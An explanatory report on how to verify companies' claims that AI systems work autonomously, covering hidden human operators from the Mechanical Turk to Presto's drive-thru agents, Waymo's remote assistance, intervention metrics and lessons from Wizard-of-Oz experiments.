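# Verifying claimed autonomy when AI systems may be secretly human-assisted

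## What hidden human help is, and who needs to detect it

Companies and laboratories often say that an AI system does a task by itself, such as turning a voicemail into text, booking a table, or writing a program. Sometimes the claim is false, and people are typing the text or calling the restaurant but nobody has told the customer. Verifying claimed autonomy means finding out whether the system works alone or people are secretly doing some or all of the work.

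Hidden human help is hard to detect because finished work doesn't reliably show who or what made it. Meeting notes can come from a speech-recognition program, a typist, or a program whose mistakes a typist has fixed. The buyer normally receives only the notes, which may read exactly the same in all three cases.

For someone checking a claim, autonomy means completing a stated task, within stated limits of time and scope, without any human act that changes the outcome. An operator is a person who performs, corrects, steers or approves the work while a company presents it as the machine's. An intervention is any human act during the task that could change its result, whoever employs the person. Hidden human assistance is a wider term for all human work that contributes to the output and that nobody discloses to the person relying on the claim.

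Much writing on AI agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions, uses a narrower idea of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. The paper grades agents by the role left to the user, from "operator" at the bottom (here the customer, not a concealed worker) to "observer" at the top. This scale is sensible for designing a product, but it counts only whoever makes the request as a user, not the vendor's own staff. An agent could therefore be at the top of the scale, with a customer who only watches, while the vendor's contractors do the work.

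### Real and apparent automation

Researchers who study how people use computers sometimes hide human help on purpose. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is automatic. Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, review the tools for such experiments and report a distinction that Nilsson and Siponen drew in 2006. Implemented automaticity is how far a system really runs without a person, and perceived automaticity is how far it seems to. The two are independent. Whoever builds the system cares a great deal whether a person has to do the "thinking", but the user's experience is the same as long as the system appears automatic.

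Nilsson and Siponen had prototypes in mind, but their two axes sort commercial products just as well.

| | People believe a machine does the work | People believe a person does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine does it** | Real automation | A machine mistaken for a person |
| **A person does it** | A hidden operator | A disclosed human service |

Both axes are matters of degree, and most of the disputed products lie somewhere between the top and bottom rows.

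In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng's humanoid robot, IRON, moved so smoothly that staff cut it open on stage, according to Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly*. *China's robots—from 'factory brains' to vacuums that can pick up your socks* (Gordon, 2025) quotes the company's chief executive, who had heard that many people thought "there was a real person hidden inside". The cut exposed wiring and mechanical joints in the leg. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* recorded that some sceptics then proposed that the suit held a person with a prosthetic leg. That theory is far-fetched, but an inspection covers only what the inspector opens. Even an empty suit would not have ruled out a person somewhere else directing the robot's movements.

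### The forms that help takes

People can do the whole task, step in when the machine fails, steer it, approve its work, pick the best of several outputs, or prepare the task beforehand. A single product may combine several of these.

The best-known example of a person doing everything is the chess automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in Vienna in 1770, later famous as the Mechanical Turk. Before a game, the presenter opened the cabinet's doors to show clockwork and apparently empty space, while a chess player inside shifted out of view on a sliding seat. During play, the hidden player followed the pieces by watching magnets under the board and used levers to move the automaton's arm. Exhibitions continued, with long gaps, until 1854. A full explanation appeared only in 1857, after a fire had destroyed the machine.

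Fireflies, which sells AI meeting notes, began similarly in 2017. Its co-founder Sam Udotong later wrote on LinkedIn that customers had paid $100 a month for an AI that was "really just two guys". He and his partner dialled in to meetings as "Fred", sat silently, took notes by hand and sent them ten minutes later. Wilkins's *Founder Admits His “AI Transcription” Startup Was Just Him Joining People’s Meetings* reports that they sat through more than 100 meetings before automating the work. PC Gamer's *$1 billion AI company co-founder admits that its $100 a month transcription* gives the same account. Both articles rely on Udotong's post, so the evidence is his own admission rather than detection by an outsider.

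Rescuing failures is subtler, because the machine does work some of the time. Facebook announced M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, in August 2015. Algorithms tried to interpret each request, and when they could not, a person "invisibly takes over", according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Big Medium's *Facebook’s perfect impossible chatbot*. Facebook declined to say how many such workers it had. Google's Duplex, which phones restaurants to make reservations, used people in a similar way. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020), a study of the workers behind French AI companies, cites a figure that people placed up to 25% of Duplex's calls as of May 2019.

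With SpinVox, a British firm that converted voicemail to text, the quarrel was about how often people stepped in. In 2009 the BBC alleged that call-centre workers in countries including South Africa and the Philippines transcribed the majority of messages. The firm had never denied using people. Its website said that its system, "the Brain", could "call on human experts for assistance", a phrase that IT Pro's *Spinvox uses people to translate voice to text* set beside a worker's remark that the machine understood nothing. SpinVox called the allegation "incorrect and inaccurate" and insisted that its software did most of the work, as IT Pro's *Spinvox fights back in voice message row* reported. One piece of the BBC's evidence, which Silicon UK's *Spinvox “Faked” Speech Transcription Service And Broke Privacy* describes, was that the same message came back transcribed five different ways. That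 points strongly to people, since conventional software of the time would be expected to give one recording one transcript. It doesn't reveal what share of all messages they handled, and the share was the whole dispute. (The sign is also weaker today, when many AI models vary their answers by design.)

In steering, a person decides what the machine writes about and the machine produces the words. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, drew worldwide attention when agents on it seemed to found a religion and declare hostility toward humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined the rhythm of posting, reasoning that an agent left alone wakes on a regular schedule and a person's prompting breaks it. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 15.3% looked autonomous. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began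 with a clearly autonomous agent. These percentages are rough, because posting rhythm is indirect evidence and nearly a third of the accounts were ambiguous. Still, the platform's weaknesses support the general picture. Li recounts that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that journalists found a way for people to post directly as any agent.

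Tubaro and colleagues quote a 2016 account of Julie Desk, a French start-up whose email assistant schedules meetings. In it, the founders say they answered every request by hand for eight months before coding the patterns they had noticed. Afterwards the software got 80% of the work right and people corrected the other 20%, but an operator still had to approve every reply before it went out. People therefore intervened in a fifth of cases if only corrections count, and in all of them if approval counts too. Approval should count, because a person who can stop a reply can change the outcome.

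Selection is probably the hardest kind of human help to detect, because the AI did produce every published output. A person who generates twenty answers and posts the best one has changed the result without writing any of it. The AI developer Nous Research gives the example of Truth Terminal, an AI persona on the social network X whose output a person copied and posted by hand. The operator may have relayed the output faithfully, but followers had no way to check.

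Preparation can be hidden human assistance, even though it happens before the task starts and so isn't an intervention. The chess automaton could move a knight to every square of the board exactly once, a puzzle that defeated most good players, because the person inside had a pegboard with the solution marked on it. On Moltbook, people write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, manner and topics in advance, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens the result to a "programmable persona". Most AI systems learn from data that people have labelled, and few buyers would feel cheated by such ordinary preparation, but they would if they learned that staff had written the answers to a demonstration's questions the night before. Many cases between these two are open to argument, which is one reason a claim of autonomy needs to state what it covers.

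### Why firms do it, and when it is defensible

Testing demand is the reason founders give most readily. Udotong advised validating a business idea by "becoming the product yourself", which is cheaper than building software that nobody wants. When Facebook closed M, it similarly said it had launched the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant", according to Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M, the messenger assistant that books dinner reservations*. The same work also produces training data, because the software can learn from each request that a person handles. Julie Desk's founders used their eight months this way, and Tubaro and colleagues see Duplex's human callers as a way of gradually training the assistant.

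Companies also hide human help for less defensible reasons. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) remarked that companies "keep getting caught outsourcing the work their technology fails to do". Low-paid workers can also be cheaper than machine learning, which needs expensive hardware and specialists as well as carefully labelled data. A former intern told Tubaro and colleagues that a luxury-travel start-up advertised automated recommendations based on customers' social media but used no machine learning and sent the work to people in Madagascar. Those workers were neither a temporary step towards automation nor a backup for it. Companies can deceive investors as well as customers, as US prosecutors alleged in the case of the shopping app Nate.

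Using people to do a machine's work can be defended if it is disclosed. Amazon named its marketplace for small online tasks Mechanical Turk and advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence", so programmers who send work there know that people will do it. Tubaro and colleagues argue from such cases that standing in for a machine is "not just about fraud". A system that hands difficult cases to a person may serve its customers better than one that guesses. Solon (2018), in *The Rise of ‘Pseudo-AI’*, reported that some start-ups found it cheaper and easier to have humans behave like robots than to have robots behave like humans, and suggested that transparency may make the practice ethical.

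But disclosure has to reach the person who relies on the claim. A programmer may know about the workers while the programmer's own customers do not. Udotong now says that Fireflies' early enterprise customers knew there was a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in a system's normal operation. He also wrote that he and his partner told customers an AI would join the meeting. Both statements could be true of different customers, or of the same customers at different times, but outsiders can't know without the original emails or contracts. Disclosure can also be too vague. SpinVox's reference to "human experts" was accurate, but customers could learn almost nothing from it about who would hear a given message.

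Hidden human help matters even to a customer who cares only about good results. *The ethical and legal ramifications of using pseudo-AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, accepts human stand-ins as a common way to prototype, ideally before the public uses the system. Once customers are using it, workers may be reading receipts and emails that those customers thought only software would see.

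### Who checks, and what they can see

A verifier is anyone who checks the claim, and verifiers differ mainly in what evidence they can get. Customers have the outputs, the time each one took to arrive, and any inspection rights in their contract. Before investing, investors can ask for payrolls and suppliers' invoices and interview engineers, though they mostly see what the company chooses to show. Auditors can compare different sets of records, within the limits of the engagement. Regulators can compel documents and testimony, but they tend to get involved after the money is gone. Evaluators, who test what a model can do, sometimes run it on their own machines and sometimes have access only through the developer's interface, where they can't see how the responses are produced.

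Asking insiders often doesn't reveal hidden human help. Tubaro and colleagues found that company leaders understand the technology best but are often unwilling or unable to disclose their use of human workers. The platforms that supply those workers have an interest in protecting their clients. The workers know what they did, but often not what it was for. For example, one man whose task was to circle tomatoes in photographs of salads could only suppose that it was useful to someone.

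An honest company whose AI system works alone may have no better evidence to show doubters than a company that is lying. Nous Research points out that a developer who holds an AI agent's passwords can act in its place without detection, and that no one can check a promise not to do so.

A verifier can err by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. The second error gets less attention. When the software company Builder.ai went bankrupt in 2025, a story spread that 700 engineers in India had been posing as its AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* retracts the newsletter's earlier repetition of the story. Former employees described a working code generator, built by about 15 engineers on top of commercial language models. Separately, the company used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers to build clients' apps, which is probably where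 the number came from. The former employees had reputations to protect, so they are not neutral sources, but their account is detailed, and the rumour came from a social media post with no reporting behind it. The rumour was probably easier to believe because Builder.ai was also accused of misleading investors about its revenue.

Weak evidence can produce the same error on a larger scale. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched their marketing in about 60% of them. Tubaro and colleagues recall that newspapers reported that the other 40% used no AI. But the lack of evidence didn't show that those companies had no AI, let alone that people were doing the work instead.

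A verifier can also reach the right answer with a bad test. In an 1836 essay on the chess automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued, among other things, that a "pure machine" would win every game. Smithsonian magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path* notes that he was right about the hoax but wrong about how it worked, since he thought the player was inside the figure rather than the cabinet. His rule about winning would also misidentify any genuine chess program that lost a game as human-assisted.

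Making a test stricter usually means accepting fewer false claims of autonomy but rejecting more true ones, and the right balance depends on who is using the test. An investor who believes a false claim loses the investment, while one who doubts a true claim only misses a deal. For someone judging whether a model is dangerous, believing a false claim exaggerates the threat, while rejecting a true one leaves a dangerous model without safeguards.

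## Stating a claim of autonomy so that it can be tested

Many false claims of autonomy last for years because their terms are vague. For example, a company might report that its system does 95% of jobs "without intervention" but not say what counts as an intervention, leaving each reader to decide. Nobody can show that the claim is wrong until the company defines the term.

### How Presto counted interventions

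Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants a voice system called Presto Voice that took drive-thru orders. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares the company's public figures with its executives' private messages. In 2022, Presto's investor presentations gave "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. In January 2023, it claimed "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95%. In registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, it also claimed that the product eliminated human order taking.

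Restaurants began using the first version built on Presto's own technology in September 2022. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to agents abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India. An agent then entered the order, and software converted the confirmation into audio for the customer. The system couldn't process any order without an agent. In a more advanced version, which Presto piloted from June 2023, agents still entered about 70% of orders.

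The published rates could be so high because they counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. That measure makes sense for a restaurant manager, since an employee who steps in to fix an order has to stop doing something else. But an investor wants to know whether software has replaced the labour, so an agent in the Philippines matters as much as a cashier in the store. One analyst who covered Presto's shares had assumed the rates counted any human involvement.

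Presto's executives saw the problem at the time. In October 2022 one told colleagues not to mention an automation rate to customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true", and they then discussed which term to use instead. In January 2023 another objected that the company was quoting its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, which it later settled without admitting or denying the findings.

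In November 2023 Presto disclosed that over 70% of Presto Voice orders required a human agent. Four weeks later it explained that this figure covered only the few restaurants in the pilot, and that at most of the others every order required one. It also disclosed that its non-intervention rate, which still counted only interventions by restaurant staff, averaged 85% across the restaurants using its own technology and reached 95% only at certain locations. The original claim therefore left out most of the people involved, and it didn't hold at most of the restaurants even for the staff it did count.

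### Three measures and how they mislead

Suppose a system like Presto's takes 1,000 orders. Off-site agents enter 700 of them, and store staff step in on 40. If the company counts only store staff, it can advertise that 960 orders, or 96%, needed no intervention. But the share that no human touched is only 30% if all 40 of the store's orders were among the agents' 700, and 26% if none were. The company needs a log of who helped with each order to give the exact figure, because two separate totals don't show how many orders were counted in both.

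Three measures describe how much people helped:

- Intervention rate = tasks with at least one intervention ÷ all tasks attempted
- Human minutes per task = total minutes people spent on the tasks ÷ all tasks attempted
- Tasks per intervention = all tasks attempted ÷ number of interventions

In the example, the intervention rate is between 70% and 74%. If an agent takes half a minute to enter an order and a store employee takes two minutes to rescue one, people spend 430 minutes, or 0.43 minutes per order. There are 740 interventions regardless of how many orders needed both kinds of help, so the system handles about 1.35 orders per intervention. Counting only interventions by store staff would raise that figure to 25.

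The intervention rate is the easiest of the three to understand, but it can overstate autonomy because abandoned tasks count as tasks without intervention. Suppose software attempts 1,000 tasks, finishes 600 alone, gets human help on 100 and abandons 300. The intervention rate is only 10%, which suggests 90% autonomy, but the software completed just 60% of the tasks by itself. Software that abandoned everything difficult would have an intervention rate near zero. The rate should therefore be reported with the share of attempted tasks that the system completed correctly with no intervention. A company can also lower the rate by routing difficult requests to people before the software "attempts" them, which removes those requests from the denominator.

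Retries cause a similar problem. If software fails twice at each of ten tasks and a person steps in to fix each one on the third try, people have intervened in all ten tasks. But a company that counts every try as a separate task can report ten interventions in thirty tasks, or 33%.

Unlike the intervention rate, human minutes per task shows whether the software saves labour, but it is a poor guide to who decided the result. The operators at Julie Desk, the email assistant described earlier, approved every reply before it went out, and each approval may have taken only seconds. The measure also depends on whether the company counts time spent watching and waiting, and time spent on tasks it later dropped.

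Tasks per intervention is a good measure for a system that rarely needs help, because "once in 5,000 tasks" is easier to grasp than 0.02%. But a one-word answer and an hour of manual work each count as one intervention. A company can also raise the figure by adding easy tasks, or by recording a long series of corrections as one session.

All three measures count the help that people gave, which may be more than the machine needed. Presto's later chief executive, Gee Lefevre, argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that remote agents had stepped in too often. A new version, "Pure AI", removed them but could still pass an order to a restaurant employee. Lefevre said its efficiency was "significantly higher" than that of the version with agents but declined to give exact numbers. Some interventions may well have been unnecessary,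 but to show this Presto would have to publish how many orders come out right when no one can step in.

### What a testable claim must fix

A claim is ready for testing when its wording settles six matters:

1. Which tasks count. The claim should cover every task that arrived, at every site, or else state a sampling rule that nobody can adjust afterwards.
2. Who counts as a human. Employees, contractors, suppliers' workers and the customer's own staff all count unless the claim names an exception.
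3. When help counts. The task needs a start and an end. Someone who corrects a transcript before delivery has intervened in it, while someone who labels the same transcript a month later, to train the software, has not. Special preparation for a demonstration falls before the start, so the company has to disclose it separately.
4. Which outputs someone discarded. If a person chose the best of twenty answers, the claim should mention the other nineteen.
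5. What happens on failure. The system might retry by itself, hand over to a person, stop and wait, or deliver something wrong.
6. The period, and the version of the software. Presto's 70% and 100% were both true in late 2023, of different versions.

This invented claim about a drive-thru system meets the listed requirements. Between 1 March and 31 May, version 4 of the software received all 400,000 orders at the 40 restaurants that used it. In 244,000 of them (61%), it sent the kitchen what the customer had asked for, and nobody in the store or elsewhere entered, corrected or approved anything between the customer's first word and payment. People helped with 120,000 (30%). In the remaining 36,000 (9%), the customer drove off or got the wrong food. The company discarded no orders from the count. A restaurant chain could check each of these numbers against its own till records and staff rotas,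 which it could not do with a claim of "95% non-intervention".

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars are a hard case for defining autonomy because the companies openly employ people to help the cars but deny that these people drive them. Remote assistance, meaning help given to a vehicle or robot from a distance, ranges from answering a question to steering. California's April 2026 vehicle rules divide this range in two, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives the car information, advice or revised goals so that it can continue a trip when it meets a situation it can't handle.

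Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote human help for the company's cars to phoning a friend. If traffic cones form an unusual pattern, the car may contact a remote human agent to find out which lane they close. The agent can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The car's software evaluates the advice and "is in control of the vehicle at all times". If a stopped car can't resume driving by itself, roadside staff may retrieve it manually.

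Other companies set different limits on remote driving. Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that nobody can drive the company's trucks remotely. Tesla wrote to the same senator that it allows direct remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. In its letter, Waymo described a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour and said it had never used the tool outside training.

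Advice can matter as much as steering. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody had touched the controls, but the answer could plainly change what the car did, so it was an intervention. (Several human drivers passed the same bus, so the mistake wasn't peculiar to remote work.)

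A ride on which a human agent gives driving advice is therefore driverless but not autonomous in the sense used here. If the car sends a request for help but resolves the situation before anyone answers, the request does not count against autonomy, because no human act has affected the ride. A remote check on whether the cabin is clean does not count against a claim about driving either, but it would count against a claim to run the whole taxi service without people.

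How often people give such advice is still unknown. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often they used remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of sessions human input changed the car's driving plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, says all seven refused to disclose the frequency. Waymo's letter called the data a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests would mean little, since the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to Markey's first question, but his second asked for the figure that would address it. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that companies' figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading" because no standard definition exists.

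Waymo's published figures, if accurate, make secret remote driving on a large scale implausible, but they leave the intervention rate almost completely open. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, and more than 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. That many agents supply 705,600 agent-minutes a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. The cars cover about ten miles for each ride, including miles without passengers, so the agents can't be driving them. They could still be advising often, because Waymo says a typical exchange lasts seconds, and at ten seconds each the agents would have time for about ten exchanges per ride.

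California's disengagement reports, the best-known public record of human intervention in automated driving, don't supply it either. From 2014 the state required companies to report when a test driver took over because the technology failed or because of other concerns, such as safety. Miles per disengagement is a version of tasks per intervention that counts each mile as a task. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

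Even one company's trend is hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated from the state's data that the robotaxi developer Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the average could also have fallen because Nuro tested on harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner.

The reports also left out commercial service. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles for 2025, whereas the California State Assembly counts 61.5 million miles of Waymo driving between 2023 and September 2025. The April 2026 rules replaced disengagement reports with other measures, including "vehicle immobilizations". An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. This measure improves on the old reports by covering commercial service,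 but it still doesn't count cases where a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again.

### Reviewed receipts and hired helpers

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers have taken, so they can leave a store without stopping at a till. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery stores (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*). By then a dispute had begun over who did the work. Tabla, a Singapore newspaper, relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that workers in India had to verify around 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon replied that these workers mainly labelled video to train the system, but might also "validate a small minority of shopping visits" when the software was unsure. *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* reports that the company said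 it was untrue that reviewers watched shoppers from afar.

The two accounts may disagree only because they count different things. If a worker checks the video before the shopper's bill is final, that is an intervention, even if the shopper left long ago, because the task is to produce a correct bill. Labeling the same video afterwards for training is not an intervention. An insider who counted both kinds of work could arrive at 700 in 1,000 while Amazon, counting only the first, arrived at a small minority. Or one of the accounts could be wrong. To settle the question, Amazon would have to replace "a small minority" with the percentage of all visits in 2022 in which a person looked at the video before the bill was final.

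A harder case is an AI agent that itself decides to involve a person. Suppose an agent with a budget has to get a photograph of a shopfront, and it pays a freelancer to take one. The freelancer's act determined the result, so the agent didn't complete the task autonomously. Asking for the help doesn't change this, just as it doesn't when a driverless car contacts a remote assistant. But the agent may have thought of hiring someone, chosen the person and checked the picture without any human guidance. "It planned and managed the job by itself" could therefore be true even though "it did the job by itself" is false. A buyer comparing labour costs needs to know whether the second claim is true, while someone worried about what agents can bring about may care more about the first.

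A very strict reading of the definition would go too far, because an agent that books a table by telephone has to speak to the restaurant's staff, who can change the outcome by refusing. A claim should therefore list in advance the people whom the task itself involves, such as those staff, and count everyone else. The freelancer could also be on the list, provided that the person relying on the claim has seen the list.

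### What published autonomy scales leave out

A company may prefer to cite a level on a published scale, which helps describe a design but is a poor substitute for a measured claim. ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), an older framework developed in the 2000s by a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates a system on the difficulty of its mission and surroundings and on its independence from people. Rating these separately is useful because a robot can be independent just because its task is easy. The best-known scale is J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, whose levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving anywhere). Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, meaning they do all the driving within certain areas or conditions.

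Several newer scales for AI agents borrow from SAE's. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) uses levels L0 to L5 to grade software that manages and analyses data, and L5 requires no human involvement. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels for medical agents. Its top level, "Fully Autonomous Operation", includes "exception triggered human escalation", so two products could both be at the highest level while one regularly sends cases to a doctor.

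| Scale | What it grades | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ALFUS | Mission, surroundings and independence from people | Help that a vendor conceals from whoever does the rating |
| SAE J3016 | Who does the driving, and where | How often remote staff give advice |
| Feng and colleagues | The role left to the user | The vendor's own workers |
| *A Survey of Data Agents* | How far responsibility passes from people to the agent | A count of how often people step in |
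| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | The clinician's part in decisions | How many cases count as exceptions |

A system's level of autonomy also doesn't indicate how well it works. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and illustrate all five of their levels with the same agent handling the same request, which is to explain generative AI's effect on the US economy. Yet according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs. If a hidden person corrected an agent's answers, its score would rise, and an evaluator who took the score as evidence of autonomy would rate the agent as more autonomous.

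## What Wizard-of-Oz experiments show about hidden operators

Researchers have been passing off a person's work as a machine's in Wizard-of-Oz experiments for more than fifty years. Their papers describe what gives an operator away and how to prevent it. Companies that hide human help seldom publish anything similar, so this research is probably the best guide to what a customer or investor can expect to notice.

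### The first experiments

The earliest case that Pettersson and Wik list dates from 1971, when a person secretly did part of the work of a self-service airline ticket machine. In 1975, a researcher named Malhotra tested a system that appeared to answer questions typed in ordinary English, while the experimenter secretly read them and composed the answers from a database and his own knowledge. Few participants realised this until he told them, and many were "extremely impressed" by the system. Its answers were far beyond any program of the time, but only someone who knew how limited those programs were would have had reason to be suspicious.

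In 1983 Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz tested whether people would tolerate a "listening typewriter" that recognised only some words. Participants dictated into a microphone, and a typist in the next room typed what they said. The system replaced any word outside a set vocabulary with a row of Xs before the text appeared on the participant's screen. The typist could have supplied the missing words, but the system removed them to imitate a machine's errors. Machine-like errors are therefore poor evidence that a machine did the work.

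Kelley named the method and, in the same year, used it to develop a calendar program that understood typed English. In the first run, the experimenter simulated the whole language system. In the second, fifteen people used a partly working program, and the experimenter stepped in only when the conversation would otherwise have stalled. As Kelley added vocabulary and functions, each new participant used fewer words the program didn't know, and the experimenter gradually intervened less. A participant in the second run would have had trouble telling how much the program was doing alone. Only the final test, in which six more people used the finished program, measured that directly.

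### What a convincing fake needs

An artificial voice may be enough to convince people that they are talking to a machine. In *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, Fraser and Gilbert (1991) built scenarios from 100 flight enquiries between people. They then asked participants to get specified flight information from a service, without telling them anything about it. The participants concluded that they were talking to a computer, although the only significant difference from an ordinary human service was the quality of the voice. Presto's drive-thru customers likewise heard a computer voice whether a person or the AI had taken the order.

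The same two researchers set three conditions for a workable simulation: a person must be able to imitate the system, the experimenters must be able to specify how it would behave, and the result must be convincing. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken-language systems, explains that the first condition rules out tasks such as heavy database work, which no person can do in a realistic time.

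In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, the operator should make the same kinds of errors as the future system, and at the same rate, which is surprisingly hard. According to the handbook, it is "almost impossible" for a person to fail deliberately on a random 5% of words, though software can add the errors if the operator types fast enough. A dishonest company's operators have an easier job, because they have no real system to match and can make any errors that customers find believable.

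The third condition is harder to meet with speech than with text. The operator's voice needs disguising, but the handbook advises only minimal precautions for text, such as showing it a line at a time to hide the operator's typing speed. It concludes that a well-designed simulation can "fool almost all subjects almost all of the time". This is a judgement from experience rather than a measured rate, and failed simulations are less likely to be published.

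Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993), in *Wizard of Oz Studies*, describe how much preparation can go into hiding a human operator. People type slowly, misspell words and vary their answers, so the team built software to hide this. Their operator could choose from about 2,300 lines of prepared text in menus, and could send "Wait..." at once while looking for a reply. Some set-ups needed 20 to 40 pilot studies. The team interviewed every participant afterwards, mainly to make sure that nobody had guessed a person was involved, and was satisfied that the method worked.

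Most experimenters control what the operator says much more tightly than what the operator understands. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction published between 2001 and 2011. Researchers constrained what the operator could make the robot say or do in 90.7% of them, but constrained what the operator could recognise in only 11%. The typical robot therefore gave limited, machine-like replies but could understand speech and gestures as well as a person can. A verifier could once learn more from a mumbled or oddly worded request than from any question about the replies, but this test works less well now that language models can handle most such requests.

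Riek also found that only two of the 54 experiments (3.7%) reported measuring the operator's errors, and 5.4% reported training the operator beforehand. Researchers therefore know much more about how to hide operators than about how often operators make errors.

### Where operators fail

Delay is the most common complaint about Wizard-of-Oz experiments. In *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024) report interviews, carried out about a decade earlier, with 20 people who had used the method. Nine said the operator caused delays, seven said the operator was hard to hide, and seven named consistency as a problem. In one experiment that Pettersson and Wik describe, some actions took over a minute to simulate and users became frustrated.

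But people tolerate a slow system if they have an explanation for it. Pettersson and Wik suggest telling participants that they are testing a prototype, and a company can get the same patience by labelling its product "beta". Operators can also be quick. In a 2010 experiment, Skantze and Hjalmarsson used a system that built its spoken replies piece by piece and corrected itself as it went, which let the operator keep up a fast conversation. An impression of speed or slowness is therefore weak evidence of whether a human is involved, although measured response times can reveal more.

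Fatigue limits how long one operator can work. One experienced operator told Pettersson and Wik that she could manage about three sessions a day, each with 30 to 60 minutes of simulation. She was also receiving participants and taking notes by herself. Other teams rotated the role or had different operators control speech and gestures, and a company can hire more operators to work in shifts.

But more operators bring more inconsistency. In a study by Lee, Mott and Lester, operators with the same protocols and training still developed different styles. A single operator can be inconsistent too. Dahlbäck and colleagues found advisory systems especially hard to fake because the operator struggled to give similar questions the same answer, even when the same user asked them. Factual questions caused less trouble because the operator could look up a stored reply. Verifiers who try to catch an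 operator by repeating a question should therefore choose one that calls for judgement, though varying answers are a weaker sign of a human now than in SpinVox's day.

Operators can also do more than a real program could. Pettersson and Wik recount how a teacher playing the part of an educational program began to chat with the participant in too human a way. Later in that project, the team stopped the operator from seeing or hearing the test room and passed on only the mouse movements that a real program would have received. This precaution suggests a test that still works, which is to check whether a product responds to information that its declared sensors and data could not have supplied. If it does, it has another source of information, which may well be a person.

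Rehearsal does not help operators with tasks that are too fast for people. Pettersson and Wik call it "highly inappropriate" to simulate action games with the Wizard-of-Oz method, because the computer's speed is often the point of the game. If a system reacts faster than any person could, no operator is making those reactions, though someone may still have prepared the system or chosen its goals.

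### Hiding an operator in plain sight

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) filmed themselves to study how researchers keep up such a deception. They asked 21 people to give spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner in a laboratory. One researcher stood beside the participant and explained each task. Another sat in the same room with a laptop and a tablet, posing as an observer, and secretly controlled the robot's voice and movements.

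Much of the operator's work was anticipating what participants would ask for. In pilot sessions, people had usually sent the robot to the nearest pile of dirt, so the operator selected that area before the participant spoke. When one participant said "move forward and clean", the operator opened a prepared sentence, typed "forward" into the gap and started the robot. The reply came about four seconds after the order. The operator also kept notes of improvised decisions, so that a phrase accepted from one participant would work for the next.

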